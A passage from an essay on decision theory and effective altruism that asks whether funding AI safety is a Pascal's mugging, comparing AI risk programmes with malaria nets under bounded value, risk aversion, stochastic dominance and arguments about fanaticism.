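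Both AI acts still do comfortably better than nets, whether or not future lives count. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, the programme has a 10^-3 chance of securing a value of 1, which is as good as saving 100 million lives for certain. The gift is as good as saving 100. If only people now alive count, the programme is as good as saving about 7.4 million lives and the gift about 7.4.

Lowering the ceiling does not change the ranking much. If the 10^11 in the formula were 10^9, which is less than the number of people alive today, the gift would still be worth about one life, four times what $1,000 of nets achieves. With Greaves and MacAskill's baseline of 0.1%, the gift's effect would be a hundred times smaller, and it would also be worth one life under the original formula. But if only people alive today counted at that baseline, the gift would be worth 0.07 of a life, and the nets would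 be better.

A ceiling changes how someone ranks risky options, but not how they rank certain outcomes. Someone who uses this formula still prefers saving a million and one people to saving a million. Under this formula, however, saving 100 trillion people for certain is worth slightly more than a 99.9% chance of saving 10^52. Kosonen finds verdicts of this kind implausible in ethics. She also shows that a ceiling, combined with the view that the value of a world is the sum of its people's well-being, can lead someone to prefer a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

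If the formula applies to everyone who ever lives, and not just to the people an act saves, then the choice between AI safety and malaria nets depends on how many people there are whom we cannot affect, which is strange. A commenter under *Concerns with difference making risk aversion* raises this problem against bounded value in general. About 10^11 people have already lived, and including them makes the gift worth 200 certain lives instead of 100. If ten trillion people also live on distant planets, it is worth about 10,000. The more people there are elsewhere, the less one extra life counts, and the more attractive a small chance of an enormous future becomes.

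### Caution about how the world turns out

People who dislike risk often accept a lower average outcome to avoid the worst results. Some decision theorists think a rational person may do this even after deciding how good each outcome is. One way to represent this caution is to square the probability of doing well.

Suppose there are two outcomes, extinction and survival, and the programme raises the probability of survival from 0.900 to 0.901. Without squaring, the gain is 0.001. With squaring it is:

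0.901² − 0.900² = 0.811801 − 0.81 = 0.0018

Caution raises the programme's value by a factor of 1.8, from 8 million lives to about 14 million. The gift's value rises in the same proportion, from 8 lives to about 14. Similarly, a household insures its home even though it expects to lose money on the policy, because a fire would be so bad that reducing the damage matters more than the average financial result.

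This reasoning treats extinction as the worst outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future might contain vast misery. Efforts to secure a long and happy future usually raise the chance of a long and miserable one too, even if by less. An expected-value maximiser can accept that, because the good outweighs the bad on average, but a cautious person gives extra weight to the misery.

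A small example shows how this can reverse the verdict. Let a good future be worth +V, a miserable one −V and extinction zero. To score a prospect, start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

score = −V + (chance of avoiding misery)² × V + (chance of a good future)² × V

Suppose that if humanity survives, the future has a 51% chance of being good, with value V, and a 49% chance of being miserable, with value −V. Extinction has value 0. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% then raises the expected value by 0.00002V. But it lowers the cautious score, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes, by about 0.00008V, so someone who decides by that score should oppose the reduction.

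The result depends on the odds. If a surviving humanity has a 60% chance of a good future, the programme raises the cautious score by about 0.00014V. But the same rule still ranks certain extinction, which scores zero, above humanity's present prospects, which score about −0.30V. Squaring can therefore rank both a small reduction in extinction risk and certain extinction above the status quo.

Pettigrew argues that morality requires risk aversion, and shows that a risk-averse rule can recommend hastening extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a reason to end humanity. In response, a reader could reject risk aversion, give less weight to lives in the far future, or deny that terrible futures are likely enough to matter.

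*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, another response, argues that even someone very averse to risk might do better to work directly on the dangers future people will face than to prevent those people from existing. For AI, that could mean trying to stop a permanent dictatorship or the mass suffering of digital minds. The paper also points out that our choices affect which people will exist and how they feel about risk, so it is unclear which attitude to risk we should adopt on their behalf.

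Pettigrew's challenge has little force against the case based on people now alive. Most of them want to go on living, and for them an AI that kills everyone is close to the worst outcome. A cautious government that considers only its own citizens has more reason to pay for the programme than one indifferent to risk.

### Caution about making a difference

A donor may also dislike the thought that a gift will achieve nothing. We can model this attitude by squaring the probability of making the difference. The programme's probability falls from 10^-3 to 10^-6, so its value falls from eight million present lives to 8,000. A billion dollars of nets saves about 250,000 people with very little uncertainty, so the nets are now about 31 times better. The $1,000 gift's probability falls from 10^-9 to 10^-18. Even if we also square the one-in-four chance that $1,000 of nets saves somebody, the nets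 are millions of times better.

The two kinds of caution give different verdicts because they compare different things. Someone who is cautious about the world looks at how humanity might end up and tries to make the worst result less likely. Someone who is cautious about their own influence compares the world with and without their act, and counts a wasted effort as a loss. The first person would support the programme because it protects humanity against the worst result, while the second would reject it because it will very likely change nothing. By the second person's reasoning, a household should also cancel its fire insurance, because most policies never pay out.

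Wanting to make a difference is natural, but it fits poorly with the aim of helping other people, because a child saved from malaria gains nothing from the donor's certainty that the gift worked. *Better difference-making views*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that this kind of caution tends to favour doing nothing, since almost any intervention might backfire. A donor who gives more weight to causing harm than to doing good could refuse to fund AI research, AI regulation and even malaria charities.

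Squaring also fails to stop the mugger if value has no ceiling. It turns Bostrom's 1 in 10^16 into 1 in 10^32, but the mugger can make up for that by multiplying his promise by 10^16. Large enough stakes offset squaring for the AI gift too. With 10^52 lives at stake, a chance of 10^-18 is still worth 10^34 lives. So someone who rejects AI safety out of caution about making a difference must also leave out future generations or add a ceiling or a cut-off.

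Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, suggests considering a long series of decisions together instead of one at a time. Good and bad luck tend to even out over the series, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This reasoning is good when applied to a charity that funds many unrelated projects, but weaker for a donor who makes forty yearly gifts to AI safety, because all forty depend on whether the same catastrophe happens and whether the same kind of research can prevent it.

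Some people dislike unknown odds more than known risks. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* treats this ambiguity aversion as a separate attitude that can change which causes a donor should support. The AI programme's 10^-3 is a guess, and the true figure might be as low as 10^-5. If a donor plans for that low figure, the programme saves 80,000 people and the nets save 250,000. But a donor who plans for the worst about the danger itself might assume a 30% risk of extinction and fund the programme. Ambiguity aversion, like risk aversion, can therefore favour either option, depending on what the donor is cautious about.

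*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines how work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare ranks under several alternatives to maximising expected value. The study belongs to a series that also tested whether maximising expected value puts existential risk above everything else. One reader summarised its results as showing that existential risk work looks worse to people who are averse to ambiguity or who strongly want to avoid making no difference, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

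According to *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, Duffy found that when she considered only the next few generations, campaigns to persuade companies to treat chickens better rarely did harm and were not the worst option under any of the rules. A donor who can't decide between rules might choose such campaigns because they do tolerably well under all of them. That is a reason to divide money among causes, but it does not show that the AI work is a mugging, because an option can be among the best under some rules and among the worst under others without having a tiny probability of success.

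### Choosing only what no other option beats

Tarsney's alternative begins with the principle, which almost nobody disputes, that one should not choose an option that another stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, one ticket might pay $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2, so it dominates and choosing the heads ticket would be foolish.

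Tarsney proposes that a person may choose any option that no other option dominates. The rule seems far too lax at first. It allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand, because the ten-life option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one life.

Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule much stricter. Consider an act with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Compared with doing nothing, it doesn't dominate, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a death. But suppose the person cares about the total amount of good in the universe and has very little idea how large that total is. Pick any target for the total:

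- The act lifts the total over the target if the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives and the act succeeds.
- It drops the total below the target if the rest of the universe exceeds it by less than one life and the act fails.

When the total is very uncertain, it is about twice as likely to fall within two lives below the target as within one life above it. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching the target, wherever the target is. It now dominates doing nothing, so the person must take it.

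Tarsney tests the effect for an agent with modest uncertainty, who is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of a thousand lives. He keeps the 50% chance of causing one death and varies the chance of the good result.

| Good result | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two lives saved | 25% | About 25.2% |
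| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | About 0.3% |

For ordinary gambles, the rule nearly matches expected value. When the case for a gamble depends on a small chance of a large payoff, the rule lets people decline it until the chance is about twelve times higher, but never forbids them from taking it.

How small a chance a person may ignore depends on how uncertain they are about everything else. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a small chance of an astronomically good future. The long shot dominates only if its probability exceeds roughly one divided by the width of the person's uncertainty, measured in lives. Tarsney thinks a width of a billion lives is a cautious figure for anyone who cares about the whole universe, which gives a limit of about 10^-9. Below that, a person may choose the certain life even if 10^52 lives are at stake, so Tarsney treats the 10^-30 long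 shot in Bostrom's calculation as optional.

Our gift's probability is right at that limit for a whole life, but the gift competes with only a quarter of a life, so its limit is about 2.5 × 10^-10. The programme competes with 250,000 lives, which raises its limit to 2.5 × 10^-4. Each act's probability is four times its limit. This margin is thin, because Tarsney's limit is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. If the uncertainty is wider than a billion lives, as he believes, the rule requires choosing each act over the nets. Unlike a fixed cut-off, the rule treats the gift and the programme alike.

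It also avoids the redescription problem, because it groups together all outcomes above a given level, however finely they are divided. Tarsney points out that the limit depends on how much good the long shot would displace, so no probability is negligible in every choice.

A drawback is that wide enough uncertainty can also require Pascal to accept the mugger's offer. Suppose his wallet is worth one happy day, or 1/20,000 of a life. If his uncertainty about the universe spans a billion lives, the threshold above which he must pay is about a 5 × 10^-14 chance that the mugger will deliver, so a chance of 10^-16 is far too small. If it spans more than about 500 billion lives, the threshold drops below 10^-16 and he has to pay.

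Tarsney accepts that his rule may require gambles that look Pascalian. He thinks this would show that those gambles are rational, because the argument for never choosing a dominated option is much stronger than anyone's intuition about tiny chances. He also argues that our uncertainty is enormous, since nobody knows how large the universe is or how many minds it contains. To refuse the mugger under this rule, a person must therefore be fairly confident about how much good exists in distant galaxies. Someone who cares only about people on Earth has less uncertainty, so the rule gives them more freedom to refuse.

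### How the two acts fare

The table compares the programme with $1 billion of malaria nets and the gift with $1,000 of nets. Each row counts only the eight billion people now alive, unless it mentions future lives.

| Rule | Programme (10^-3) | Gift (10^-9) | Bostrom's mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Beats nets, 32 to 1 | Beats nets, 32 to 1 | Pay |
| Ignore improbable outcomes (Tail Discounting) | Beats nets | Beats nets | Refuse, if the cut-off is above 10^-16 |
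| Ignore a chance of making the difference below 10^-6 | Beats nets | Worthless, unless donors count as a group | Refuse |
| The same, with Monton's cut-off | Beats nets | Beats nets | Refuse |
| Ceiling on value, with 10^52 future lives | Worth 100 million certain lives; beats nets | Worth 100 certain lives; beats nets | Refuse |
| Caution about the world, with extinction as the worst outcome | Worth 1.8 times its expected value | The same | Pay, if he raises his offer |
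| Caution about the world, if the long future may well be miserable | Can count as harmful | Can count as harmful | Pay, if he raises his offer |
| Caution about making a difference | Loses to nets, 31 to 1 | Loses to nets by a factor of millions | Pay, if he raises his offer |
| Stochastic dominance, with 10^52 future lives | Required, by a thin margin if uncertainty spans a billion lives | The same | Optional if uncertainty spans a billion lives; required if it spans much more than 500 billion |

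## Can proponents reject Pascalian reasoning if longtermism relies on it?

Many people who work on AI risk would refuse to pay the mugger, and they deny that their case resembles his. Some philosophers whose work supports the same cause think refusing him is harder to justify than paying. Critics can therefore accuse the movement of rejecting Pascalian reasoning in public while using it to set priorities.

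### Advocates who disown it

Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* notes that Yudkowsky has consistently argued against paying the mugger. It also summarises the usual defence of AI safety work, that its chance of success is closer to 1% than to one in 3^^^3. Thornley's objection applies here, because 1% is a common estimate of the risk from AI, and any single project is likely to reduce that risk by far less than one percentage point.

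In 2013 Yudkowsky gave a different reason, writing that there is "no need to go on tracking tiny probabilities" when people can expect medium-sized chances of reducing existential risk. The first half of his sentence is awkwardly worded, but he seems to say that even a tiny chance of reducing existential risk can't be given up for work that doesn't lead to "a happy intergalactic civilization". If so, he ignores tiny chances because better ones are available, and he would still rank them above malaria nets if they were his only chances of reducing that risk.

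In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström denied relying on Pascalian reasoning. He was answering the objection that a superintelligent AI would work out what is morally right and act on it. He doubts this but can't rule it out, so he concluded that the possibility lowers the risk without bringing it to zero. Because "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", he added that he is not making "Pascal's Wager-type arguments" and that he puts the risk over the next hundred years near 10%. That figure is a baseline risk, so it doesn't show how much he thinks anyone can reduce it.

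### One small trade at a time

Greaves and MacAskill devote a section of *The case for strong longtermism* to the worry that their view is fanatical, and they keep the view. Their cautious figures make it easier to keep, since they estimate that $1 billion would reduce risk by 10^-5, which is small but not minute. Wilkinson defends fanaticism itself, and tries to do so without assuming that people should maximise expected value.

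The core argument is a chain of trades that Wilkinson credits to Beckstead. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine God giving a ticket to a dying person. Suppose the ticket guarantees one more year of happy life, and someone offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99% chance of ten years. Most people would accept. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.99.

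| Trades accepted | Years of life, if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 3,666 | 10^3,666 | Just under 1 in 10^16 |

If every trade is an improvement, the last ticket must be the best. But its chance of working is about the same as the chance that the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue keeps his promise, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

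A person might refuse because extra years stop mattering to someone who already has billions of them. Wilkinson avoids this reply by using separate lives, since the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. His argument requires that, for some fixed fraction below one (0.99 in the table), a person is always willing to multiply the chance of success by that fraction if the prize grows enough.

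The fraction of the chance given up has to be the same in every trade. Someone who gives up a quarter of the chance in the first trade, a ninth of what remains in the second, a sixteenth in the third, and so on, can accept every offer and never fall below half the original chance. A person who wants to reject fanaticism must therefore become steadily less willing to take risks, or stop trading at some point, however large the next prize is.

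### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features:

- A reckless theory tells people to give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Someone who follows it keeps the last ticket.
- A timid theory permits people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Someone who follows it stops trading at some point, even if the next ticket offers a trillion times as many years for a millionth less chance.
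- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who follows it can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last.

Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives everyday examples of the first two faults. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because you have a ticket for tomorrow's lottery.

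Wilkinson argues that timid rules, such as putting a ceiling on value or ignoring probabilities below a cut-off, also rank similar choices inconsistently. Under the ceiling used earlier, saving N lives is worth N ÷ (N + 10^11). A person who follows this rule prefers a 50% chance of saving three people to saving one for certain. If the numbers of people are a trillion times larger, the certain option is worth 0.91 and the gamble only 0.48, so the same person chooses the certain option. Wilkinson thinks that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept reversals like this or let minuscule differences in probability decide between options in absurd ways.

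He adds two objections about people whom nobody can affect. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let the choice between two charities depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. They may also have to prefer the safe option now, even though they know they would prefer the gamble after learning more about the ancient world, whatever historians discovered.

Philosophers dispute these arguments. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined Wilkinson's argument about learning more and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the argument from ancient Egypt against objections by Russell and another philosopher. Kosonen argues that three plausible principles of rationality together imply fanaticism, but that two of them alone imply it is false. The three therefore can't all be true, and she concludes that people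 must give up some intuitively compelling principle.

Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism on the grounds that a person lives only once, so someone who takes fanatical gambles will probably never win one. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and if all of them accept such gambles, some of the gambles will eventually succeed.

Kosonen describes a case in which a long series of gambles will almost certainly all fail. Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years, for 20 million tosses in all. Heads will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails will bring fifty years of excruciating pain to everyone on Earth. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. An expected-value maximiser with no ceiling on value accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy,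 even for the population as a whole over the full billion years. Wilkinson's reply therefore works only when there are enough gambles for one to have a fair chance of success.

One response is to refuse the mugger without giving a rule for doing so. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel about Beckstead and Thomas's paper, compares decision theory to a tool that breaks when values are huge. He thinks people can set it aside when it gives a bad result without being irrational. An advocate of AI safety could refuse the mugger on these grounds, but would then have little basis for telling a donor who prefers malaria nets that she must change her mind because of a calculation involving 10^52 lives.

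### Tarsney's million dollars

Longtermism may hold even if fanaticism is false, because it may not depend on tiny probabilities. Tarsney tests this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two hypothetical $1 million grants. The public health grant would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. The existential risk grant, which might fund pandemic research, would raise the chance that civilisation exists in the year 3022.

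His estimate of that increase is deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for a thousand years on nothing but survival, it could improve its chances by one percentage point. A million dollars buys 20,000 hours out of about 10^16, so its share is:

20,000 ÷ 10^16 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^-14

The benefit lasts until a later catastrophe or a replacement civilisation cancels it. Let r be the average number of such events per year. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion years of healthy life every year, the grant is worth roughly:

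2 × 10^-14 × 6 × 10^9 ÷ r = 0.00012 ÷ r years of healthy life

To match the public health grant's 10,000 years, r has to be about 1.2 × 10^-8, or one event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers that very demanding, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth sooner. If people instead spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around each star, one event about every 7,400 years is rare enough to match the public health grant. The table shows the existential risk grant's value as a multiple of the public health grant's.

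| Average time between cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Nobody knows which row or column is right, so Tarsney spreads his credence across them. He gives space settlement at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it happens, he gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation lasts a million years or more between such events. Multiplying these minimums gives a one in a million chance that the existential risk grant is worth 47 million times as much as the alternative, which makes it about 47 times better in expectation.

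This advantage depends on a very small probability. The favourable future has a one in a million chance, and within it the grant has a 2 × 10^-14 chance of making the difference, so the combined probability is 2 × 10^-20. In Bostrom's story, Pascal thinks the mugger is 5,000 times more likely than that to keep his promise. If Tarsney also allows a one in a million chance that future people build computers around stars and fill them with happy minds, the grant becomes more than 150 billion times better, but this depends on a probability of 2 × 10^-26. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of such computers might be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thinks that figure is overconfident, but using it would remove these computers from the calculation.

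Tarsney proposes a rough measure of how Pascalian a choice is. It lists each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, discards the same small probability from both ends, and finds how much must be discarded before the ranking changes. On his cautious assumptions, discarding 10^-18 or less might be enough to put public health first. But if $1 million cuts the risk by 10^-7, as another estimate he cites implies, and each of the favourable assumptions about the future is more likely than not, the ranking might not change until 10^-8 or more is discarded. He warns against taking these figures literally. He concludes that the case for longtermism may need either empirical assumptions that are plausible but not obvious, or a willingness to act on minute probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

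Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply that $1 million spent on AI cuts the risk by 10^-8. That is 500,000 times Tarsney's 2 × 10^-14, which is not an estimate for AI. An advocate who can defend a figure near 10^-8 doesn't need to tolerate Pascalian reasoning. In one of Tarsney's examples, a cut of 10^-10 is enough even without space settlement, provided that the solar system one day holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does now and events that would cancel the effect happen less than about once in 170 years.

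The case for longtermism can also rest on a small credence in a moral theory. Tarsney notes that people who are unsure whether to count future lives might apply expected value to moral theories too. If someone gives a 1% credence to the theory that all 10^16 of Bostrom's future lives count equally, that theory contributes 10^14 expected lives and outweighs her other moral views. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral doubt this way. An advocate who dismisses the tiny probability that the mugger is honest should, for the same reason, be wary of relying on a tiny credence in a moral theory.

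### When the charge of inconsistency is fair

The proponents who reject Pascalian reasoning are partly different people from those who rely on it. Häggström can reject Pascalian arguments without being responsible for Wilkinson's views, and their disagreement does not make the movement inconsistent.

One person, such as Wilkinson, could also accept fanaticism and still say that the case for a national AI programme doesn't depend on it. The $1 billion programme in the earlier comparison of decision rules saves eight million living people in expectation, whether or not fanaticism is true. Proponents are inconsistent only if they deny that minute probabilities can justify a conclusion and then draw one that depends entirely on such probabilities.

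A simple calculation shows which conclusions are of that kind. AI work matches malaria nets when the number of lives at stake equals the number of people the nets would save for the same money, divided by the amount the AI work reduces the risk.

| Spending on AI | Cut in the risk | Lives saved by nets for the same money | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, removing 1% of a 10% risk | 10^-3 | 250,000 | 250 million |
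| $1 billion, removing 1% of a 0.1% risk | 10^-5 | 250,000 | 25 billion |
| $1 billion, removing a millionth of a 10% risk | 10^-7 | 250,000 | 2.5 trillion |
| $1 million, with Tarsney's cautious figure | 2 × 10^-14 | 250 | 1.25 × 10^16 |
| $1,000, with Matthews's 10^-17 | 10^-17 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10^16 |

The first row requires far fewer people than the eight billion now alive. The second requires about three times the number now alive, so it depends on counting people not yet born, but even Thorstad's projection of a shrinking population includes twenty to thirty billion of them. A longtermist can accept the second row without relying on a minute probability. The last two rows require slightly more people than Bostrom's lowest estimate of the total future population, and their chance of success is tiny.

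The third row has the same 10% danger as the first but needs 10,000 times as many lives. So an advocate who cites the 10% to a sceptic has not shown that AI work should come before global health.

Suppose a fundraiser tells a sceptical donor that AI safety is nothing like a Pascal's mugging, because researchers put the risk at 10%. The donor asks what his $10 million project would achieve, and he admits it would lower the risk by about one in a billion. If only people now alive count, that saves an expected eight lives, while spending the money on malaria nets would save 2,500. He answers that 10^16 future lives are at stake, so the project saves an expected ten million. The 10% figure made the cause sound ordinary, but his project beats nets only if future lives count. His case therefore depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, which is the kind of argument he had said he didn't need.

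He has three honest replies. He could give evidence that the project would cut the risk by more than about three in ten million, which would make it better than nets even if only living people count. He could accept that nets are the better use of this particular $10 million and still support larger or more effective AI programmes. Or he could say that his ranking depends on future generations and on a one in a billion chance, and defend both. That chance is a thousand times smaller than Lewis's cautious threshold but ten times larger than the figure Lewis calls reasonably Pascalian.

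A listener can find out which argument an advocate relies on by asking whether they would still choose AI if the chance of success were a thousand times smaller. The national programme would then save 8,000 living people instead of eight million, and nets would save about thirty times as many. An advocate whose argument relies on the people now alive would have to switch to nets, so one who still chose AI would be relying on the size of the future.
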